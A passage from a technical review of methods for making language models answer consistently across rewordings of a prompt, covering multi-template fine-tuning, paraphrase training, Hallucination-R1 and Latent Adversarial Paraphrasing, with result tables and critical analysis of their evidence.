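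The ranking scores are also suspiciously low. If the 11 datasets count equally, random guessing would score about 42%, so even the 8-billion-parameter models were close to guessing on their worst templates. The low scores may result from the flaw that Hua and colleagues found in likelihood scoring, so the test can't prove that the models learned only the format. Using a judge model to grade the written answers for correctness would separate format from content better than either measure.

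Under ranking, PPCL did noticeably better than plain multi-template training on one model, Llama3.1-8B. It raised worst-template accuracy from 45.78% to 48.71%, while plain multi-template training lowered it slightly.

These results all come from models with up to 8 billion parameters, tested on tasks with short answers, mostly chosen from a fixed set of options. Sadrieh and Štefánik note that wording may affect long answers differently, and that larger models may make better use of varied training data.

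### Four hundred templates for one task

A developer usually knows the task in advance and needs the model to handle only new wordings of it. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied this easier case in *PAFT*. They had ten language models write templates for each task, some with human-written examples to follow and some without. This produced about 400 templates for training and 50 for testing. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each task, switching to a random template every few updates, much as the later study used one template per batch.

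The next table compares this with fine-tuning on a single template chosen by an automatic search. Each cell gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across the test templates, followed by the share of those templates that exceeded the threshold.

| Task and threshold | One selected template | Many templates |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, 90% | 92.46 ± 2.43, 86% above | 93.83 ± 0.70, 100% above |
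| PIQA, 85% | 83.52 ± 2.23, 27% above | 89.33 ± 0.63, 100% above |
| WinoGrande, 80% | 74.75 ± 3.81, 0% above | 82.09 ± 0.81, 100% above |
| RACE (middle school), 85% | 83.50 ± 5.05, 51% above | 87.26 ± 2.23, 94% above |
| RACE (high school), 85% | 82.36 ± 4.53, 35% above | 85.17 ± 1.71, 73% above |

Wei and colleagues don't report accuracy on the worst template, but it must have risen on three tasks, given the share of templates above the accuracy threshold. On WinoGrande, all 50 templates exceeded 80%. With one selected template, the worst can't have exceeded the mean of 74.75%, so worst-case accuracy rose by more than five points. By the same reasoning, it rose by more than one point on PIQA. It also rose on HellaSwag, where some templates had been at or below the threshold and none were afterwards.

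The published figures contain some errors, so these conclusions call for caution. Shares of 50 test templates must be multiples of 2%, so the reported 27% and 73% can't be right. In another comparison, a model with a mean of 92.35% on HellaSwag supposedly had no template above 90%, which is impossible. One of the listed HellaSwag test templates is identical to a training template, so the test wordings were not entirely new.

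The models' speed also suggests that format matters. Answering the test questions took an average of 1.02 hours after training on many templates and more than four hours after training on any single one. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to their model writing fewer tokens. The tasks require only a one-letter answer, so the single-template models had probably learned to answer briefly only with the template they were trained on, and often wrote at length with others.

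A developer may not need hundreds of templates. Wei and colleagues found that about ten good ones gave most of the benefit.

### Teaching the model to paraphrase first

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained models to check their own answers against a paraphrase. The data came from four collections of multiple-choice questions, three on general knowledge and one on mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote one paraphrase of every question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then answered all three wordings with the options in eight orders. Choi kept a question only if the model was right in all eight orders for exactly one or two of the three wordings.

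During fine-tuning, the model learned to restate the question, write a paraphrase, confirm that the same option was still correct, and then answer. Choi measured consistency as the standard deviation of accuracy across each question's three wordings, averaged over all questions. The published metric, XParaCon, is the negative base-2 logarithm of that average. The table shows the values converted back to standard deviations.

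| Model and subject | Accuracy | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1 → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8 → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 points |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7 → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 points |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4 → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2 → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 points |
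| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2 → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 points |

The spread shrank in five of the six cases, but Choi doesn't report how often a model was right under all three wordings. If the three accuracies for each question are evenly spaced, Llama's per-query worst score would have risen by an estimated seven to nine points on general knowledge. On mathematics, it would have risen by only one or two points, while the average fell by more than five.

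Two features of the design favour the fine-tuned models. At test time, they were prompted to paraphrase and check, while the untrained models received an ordinary prompt. The instruction alone might have helped, and the study doesn't test it without the training. The questions were also selected because Llama-3.1-8B had answered them inconsistently, so almost any change to that model would probably make it look more consistent. On general knowledge, its spread fell by 26%, compared with 12% for Mistral-7B and 5% for Qwen3-4B, which weren't used to select the questions.

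### Training on paraphrases that cause mistakes

Random paraphrases may teach a model little if it already handles most of them. *Hallucination-R1* describes how to produce harder ones by using reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to paraphrase factual questions. In the first stage, the training rewards the model for keeping the meaning and varying the wording. In the second, it rewards a paraphrase only if it also makes another model answer wrongly. A judge model checks the meaning, and paraphrases that fail this check get no reward.

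The resulting paraphrases also caused mistakes in models that had no part in the training. GPT-5 got at least one of five paraphrases wrong for 26% of the questions in the SimpleQuestions dataset that it answered correctly in their original wording. The same was true of 18% of such questions in PopQA, another set of factual questions.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on such paraphrases of SimpleQuestions training questions, each with its correct answer. For the test, four different models wrote eight paraphrases of each question, and the judge removed those that changed the meaning. The table shows results for two of these paraphrasers before and after fine-tuning, with the per-query worst score in the second column and the per-query best in the last.

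| Test questions and paraphraser | Right under every phrasing | Paraphrases answered correctly | Right under at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, Hallucination-R1 | 6.08 → 16.93% | 21.17 → 26.36% | 38.33 → 35.44% |
| SimpleQuestions, DeepSeek-V3 | 5.72 → 18.33% | 21.59 → 26.26% | 42.03 → 35.96% |
| PopQA, Hallucination-R1 | 3.79 → 8.06% | 14.30 → 16.95% | 24.32 → 23.03% |
| PopQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 6.09 → 10.62% | 15.90 → 17.88% | 26.47 → 24.49% |

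This is the most direct evidence that training on varied phrasings can improve worst-case performance on individual questions. The share of questions answered correctly under every phrasing rose by 3 to 13 points across all four paraphrasers and both datasets, and in each case it rose more than average accuracy did. The gain was smaller on PopQA, which was not in the training data. Three of the four test paraphrasers were different from the one that wrote the training data, so the model can't simply have learned one paraphraser's style.

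The per-query best score fell in every case, which fits the paper's interpretation that the model became more consistent on facts it already knew and learned few new ones. With Hallucination-R1's paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, the share of questions that the model answered correctly under some phrasings and incorrectly under others fell from 32% to 19%. Of the questions it answered correctly under at least one phrasing, it still answered more than half incorrectly under another.

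It is less clear that the difficult paraphrases caused the improvement, because the experiment compares the fine-tuned model only with the original Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning on the original SimpleQuestions questions might also have made the model's answers more consistent, by teaching it what kind of answer the dataset requires. Ordinary paraphrases might have worked as well as the ones selected for causing mistakes. Two more training runs, one on the original questions and one on ordinary paraphrases, would separate these effects.

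## Training against simulated bad phrasings

In multi-template training, every phrasing of a task counts equally, so one phrasing that the model handles badly has little influence on the weights. A developer who wants to improve worst-case performance could instead train on whichever phrasing the model currently handles worst.

### Minimising the highest loss

Write loss(q, p) for the penalty on the model's answer to query q under phrasing p. Training on many phrasings tries to

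choose weights to minimise mean over q of [ mean over p of loss(q, p) ],

whereas worst-case training tries to

choose weights to minimise mean over q of [ max over p of loss(q, p) ].

The second formula is called a min-max objective because the program searches for the phrasing with the highest loss and then for weights that lower that loss. It corresponds to the per-query worst score, whereas the maximum over templates of the mean loss over queries would correspond to the worst-template score.

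Suppose a query has ten phrasings, nine with a loss of 0.2 and one with a loss of 2.0, and training can either lower the nine to 0.15 or lower the one to 1.7. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it would improve the nine phrasings that already work, because that brings the average to 0.335 rather than 0.35. Worst-case training minimizes the highest loss, so it would improve the bad phrasing instead.

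Training a model against the worst phrasing of a request is hard because nobody knows that phrasing in advance. A request has too many phrasings to list, and the worst one can change as training alters the weights. Cao and colleagues also found that the worst phrasing differs between models and is hard to predict.

A developer could generate ten paraphrases of each training query, calculate the loss of the reference answer under each, and train on the paraphrase with the highest loss. This needs no new labels, but it would also pick out faulty paraphrases. If one of the ten asks for something slightly different, the reference answer no longer fits it, so its loss will probably be the highest. The developer would then keep training the model to give a wrong answer. Figures from Faghih and colleagues implied that about half the questions in GSM8K had at least one faulty paraphrase. If the developer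 trained on the average loss across all ten paraphrases instead, a faulty one would have only a tenth of the influence.

### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez alter the model's hidden states while it processes the original query. The altered states are meant to simulate a bad rewording, so the method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), uses no written paraphrases.

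LAP adapts latent adversarial training (LAT), which researchers had used mainly against jailbreaks and other attacks. LAT adds a list of numbers δ, called a perturbation, to the hidden states after one layer. In the version that suits ordinary training data, the program looks for the perturbation that does the most harm, up to a fixed size, and trains the model to answer well despite it:

choose weights to minimise mean over q of [ max over δ of loss(q, δ) ], with the size of δ at most ε.

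Nothing in this formula keeps the meaning of the query intact. LAP therefore turns the inner problem around and looks for the largest perturbation that barely affects the loss:

choose δ to maximise the size of δ, with | loss with δ − loss without δ | at most ε.

Fu and Barez chose to maximise size because they had found that a query's worst paraphrase tends to lie far from the original in the model's hidden states. Training on one query and its reference answer works as follows:

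1. The program calculates the loss on the reference answer in the usual way.
2. It adds a perturbation after one layer and calculates the loss again.
3. It adjusts the perturbation to lower the quantity −(size of δ) + λ × ( | change in loss | − ε ).
4. It adjusts λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the price of exceeding the margin ε. The multiplier grows if the loss has risen by more than ε and shrinks otherwise.
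5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 several times while the model's weights stay fixed. This is the inner loop.
6. In the outer loop, it holds the perturbation fixed and adjusts the weights to make the reference answer more probable.

Suppose the ordinary loss is 1.00 and the margin is 0.05. If a perturbation raises the loss to 1.03, λ shrinks and the next step mostly makes the perturbation larger. If the loss reaches 1.20, λ grows until the steps move the perturbation back towards states from which the model can still produce the answer.

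LAP skips these steps for a random share of the examples and fine-tunes on them as usual. It uses perturbations only during training, so generating an answer takes no more compute than before. LAP always trains the model toward a reference answer, so it doesn't reward consistently wrong answers, as a consistency loss without labels can.

### Is an unchanged loss the same as an unchanged meaning?

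LAP treats a perturbation as a paraphrase if the reference answer stays about as probable as before. Fu and Barez reason that rewording a request without changing its meaning usually doesn't raise the loss much. That may be true, but a perturbation can also change the meaning without raising the loss. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "Where is the Louvre?" have different meanings but the same answer. Such coincidences are less likely when the answer is long and specific, because the hidden states must preserve more of the request to predict it. But the largest perturbation that keeps the answer probable could also be one that later layers don't use, and it might not resemble the effect of any rewording.

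A more serious problem is that the limit on the loss excludes the cases that matter most. A bad phrasing lowers the probability the model gives to good answers, which raises the loss. Fu and Barez examined margins of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. If they averaged the loss over tokens, as is usual, a rise of 0.10 lowers the typical probability of each token by about 10%. A paraphrase that turned a good answer into a useless one would probably raise the loss far more. LAP therefore trains on distant changes that do little harm, and relies on the modest correlation between distance and harm to protect the model against real bad phrasings. It doesn't strictly solve the min-max problem above, because its inner loop doesn't maximize the loss.

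The simulated changes also seem small. In Fu and Barez's plots for Llama-3-8B, the perturbations grow steadily over eight steps to a size of at most about 0.35, while the distances they measured between real prompts in Llama-2-13b-chat were mostly between 10 and 35. The comparison is rough because hidden states differ in scale between models and the paper may have calculated the two sizes differently. Still, a perturbation at least about 30 times smaller than the distance it is supposed to imitate may be closer to slight noise than to a rewording. The perturbations grew at about the same rate whatever the margin and were still growing at the last step, which suggests that the number of steps limited their size more than the loss did.

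### Results on RobustAlpacaEval

Fu and Barez fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a collection of requests with rated answers. They then tested them on RobustAlpacaEval, with its eleven phrasings of each query. GPT-4o mini estimated the probability that each answer beat GPT-4's answer to the original phrasing. They compared LAP with ordinary fine-tuning and six other methods:

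- Added paraphrases: ordinary fine-tuning with paraphrases of 10,000 queries added to the data.
- Prompt consistency: a form of swarm distillation, using the same paraphrases.
- LAT: the older method, without LAP's limit on the loss.
- Universal self-consistency: the fine-tuned model writes four drafts and picks the one most consistent with the others.
- Self-refinement by the fine-tuned model.
- Mixture-of-Agents: four copies of the fine-tuned model write drafts, and a second layer of four combines them into new answers.

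Each cell in the table gives the per-query worst, average and per-query best win rates.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B (40 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44 / 15.39 / 47.24 | 0.01 / 12.62 / 43.62 | 0.04 / 13.24 / 37.03 |
| Added paraphrases | 1.77 / 13.75 / 39.78 | 1.64 / 12.38 / 44.33 | 2.50 / 13.34 / 40.36 |
| Prompt consistency | 3.09 / 11.64 / 37.76 | 1.00 / 10.50 / 42.85 | 1.36 / 12.99 / 39.73 |
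| LAT | 2.04 / 14.98 / 45.23 | 1.38 / 12.06 / 37.32 | 2.50 / 13.81 / 35.61 |
| LAP | 1.99 / 15.48 / 49.79 | 1.59 / 14.05 / 41.93 | 4.01 / 14.08 / 37.08 |
| Universal self-consistency | 1.01 / 15.22 / 45.91 | 1.85 / 12.25 / 39.30 | 1.77 / 14.81 / 44.95 |
| Self-refinement | 1.00 / 6.74 / 28.82 | 0.00 / 7.40 / 29.82 | 2.50 / 5.64 / 23.49 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 0.00 / 12.19 / 40.33 | 0.00 / 8.18 / 32.04 | 0.00 / 7.82 / 36.96 |

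LAP's worst score was higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning on all three models, by 0.55 points on Llama-3-8B, 1.58 on Mistral and 3.97 on Llama-2-13B. These are the gains of "0.5% to 4%" claimed in the paper's abstract. Llama-3-8B and Mistral were each tested on 100 queries, so one query is worth one point, and their gains amount to about half a query and one and a half queries. Llama-2-13B was tested on 40 queries worth 2.5 points each, so its gain is also about one and a half queries. The three gains total fewer than four queries out of 240.

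Three methods have a worst score of exactly 2.50 on Llama-2-13B, the score a model would get by beating GPT-4 under every phrasing of one query and losing under at least one phrasing of each of the others. One of the three, self-refinement, has by far the lowest average for that model, yet its worst score is higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning, so the difference in worst scores is probably mostly luck.

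Sampling makes the problem worse. The models sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and answered each phrasing once, so one unlucky answer to any of the eleven phrasings lowers a query's worst score. Since these models won only about one comparison in seven on average, almost every query has a worst score near zero under any method. With a weaker reference model, the worst scores could differ more between methods.

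Ordinary fine-tuning had the lowest floor of the five training methods on every model in the table. This is harder to attribute to chance than the other differences, since its probability would be one in 125 if all five methods were equally good. But the pattern is easy to spot after the fact, and each method was trained only once on each model, so it deserves less weight than that figure suggests. It is some evidence that training for robustness raises the floor a little, but not that LAP does this better than the other methods. LAP had the highest floor only on Llama-2-13B, the model with the fewest test queries.

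### A higher floor at the cost of the average

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, prompt consistency raised the worst-case score and lowered the average on all three models. The average fell by 0.25 points on Llama-2-13B, 2.12 on Mistral-7B and 3.75 on Llama-3-8B (from 15.39 to 11.64). Prompt consistency had the highest worst-case score on Llama-3-8B, at 3.09, but the typical user of that model would lose more than twice as many points as the user with the worst phrasing would gain.

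Cao and colleagues had found that a similar method reduced worst-case performance on two of three Llama 2 models. The two studies used different models, data and judges, but the changes are so small that the results may not conflict. Average performance fell in both studies.

LAP had the better balance, with a higher average than ordinary fine-tuning on every model. Its average was also 0.7 to 1.7 points higher than that of training with added paraphrases, and it didn't need anyone to write paraphrases. The worst-case scores of these two methods were almost equal on the models with 100 test queries (1.99 against 1.77, and 1.59 against 1.64). So there is no sign that simulating bad phrasings raises worst-case scores more than training on paraphrases does, although the added paraphrases covered only 10,000 queries.

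Self-refinement again roughly halved the average, and Mixture-of-Agents had a floor of zero on every model. Fu and Barez suggest that both need a more capable model to judge and combine drafts. Universal self-consistency did better and had the highest average on Llama-2-13B. But its four drafts all come from the user's own phrasing, so a bad phrasing affects all of them. The comparison doesn't include combining answers over several phrasings, which gave Cao and colleagues much higher floors.

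### Two different scores for the same method

Fu and Barez also ran an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. LAP's floor on Llama-3-8B is 4.98 in the ablation but 1.99 in the main comparison. The first two rows of the next table come from the main comparison and the others from the ablation.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44 | 15.39 | 47.24 |
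| LAP | 1.99 | 15.48 | 49.79 |
| LAP, as listed in the ablation | 4.98 | 17.94 | 53.39 |
| Both kinds of training on every example | 4.67 | 17.49 | 48.55 |
| Perturbed training only | 0.30 | 11.42 | 46.44 |
| No limit on the loss | 1.56 | 16.68 | 45.81 |

Neither the March 2025 preprint nor the November 2025 conference version explains the mismatch. The ablation results may come from a different training run, different settings or a new sample of answers. The two results for the same method on the same benchmark differ by 2.99 points, more than five times LAP's gain over ordinary fine-tuning on this model. Their averages differ by 2.46 points, while LAP's gain in the average was 0.09 points.

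The ablation has no row labeled as ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the 4.98 is due to LAP. The paper describes the row "both kinds of training on every example" as the setting p = 0, where p is the share of examples that get a perturbation. But in the printed algorithm, p = 0 means that no example is perturbed, which would make this row ordinary fine-tuning. If the code followed the printed algorithm, LAP's gain in the ablation would be only 0.31 points.

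Removing the limit on the loss lowered the floor from 4.98 to 1.56, which Fu and Barez take as support for the limit. Without the limit, the inner loop enlarges its starting perturbation regardless of the loss, so this variant is close to training with random noise. Some limit on the loss is probably useful, but the drop of 3.42 points is barely larger than the unexplained difference between the two LAP results.

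A further test gave Llama-3-8B additional training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. Using LAP instead of ordinary fine-tuning before DPO raised the average score from 24.61 to 31.53 and the best from 60.95 to 71.20, but the worst only from 4.83 to 5.12. If these gains are real, they mostly helped users whose phrasings already worked.

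LAP barely changed accuracy across six benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Average accuracy went from 59.86% to 60.43% on Llama-3-8B and from 58.72% to 58.36% on Mistral-7B. LAT, by contrast, lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the easier ARC questions from 80.30% to 62.84%.

### Other worst-case objectives

Few researchers have trained a model's weights on the worst phrasing of each request. An established method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), could do something similar for templates. It divides the training data into groups and tries to

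choose weights to minimise max over ω of [ sum over groups g of ω(g) × mean loss on group g ],

where the ω(g) are shares that add up to 1. If they can take any values, the maximum puts the whole share on the group with the highest loss. With one group per template, this would be the objective for the worst-template score.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to mathematics problems, in groups that seem to reflect difficulty rather than wording. In a small test on the MATH benchmark, the lowest success rate of any group was 39.6% with this method, compared with 33.92% with standard reinforcement learning. So training can improve results for the worst group when the program can identify the groups in advance. A developer's templates would meet that condition, but future users' wordings would not.

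*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) adds group DRO, perturbations of the prompt's embedding and an allowance for unreliable preference labels to a form of DPO. The perturbation raises the loss as much as possible for its size, so it resembles LAT more than LAP. Jian and Yang intend it to cover changes in the kinds of prompts a model receives, for example across subjects or over time, and rewording is at most one of these changes. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) is motivated by small shifts in wording, but its method gives extra weight to difficult parts of the answer. It raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 4.4 points over a similar method without this weighting, but that result doesn't measure accuracy on the worst phrasing.

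Reinforcement learning could target worst-case performance by giving the most weight to the paraphrase with the lowest-scoring answers. Published methods reward similarity instead. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), the reward for an answer is its average similarity to the answers for other paraphrases of the query. If three of four paraphrases lead to the same wrong answer, the correct answer gets the lowest reward. Adding a reward for accuracy, which the method allows when the right answer is known, reduces this risk. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) combines a reward for helpfulness with one for giving similar amounts of information under equivalent prompts. Making the better answer worse would satisfy this consistency reward, just as it would satisfy a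 consistency loss.

The best evidence on unseen phrasings still comes from *Hallucination-R1*. It simulated bad phrasings as text, so a judge model could check their meaning, which isn't possible with perturbations that can't be read as text. But its fine-tuning was ordinary average-case training on those paraphrases and did not search for the one the model currently handled worst.

Training can also improve worst-case performance somewhat without varying the prompt's wording. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) samples 32 answers to each prompt, takes the lowest score, and averages these scores over prompts. Its reinforcement learning method, which treats the model's confident passages differently in correct and incorrect answers, raised this average by 6.1 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter version. Making a model more reliable on a single phrasing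 should also raise its worst score per query across several phrasings, even if its sensitivity to wording stays the same.
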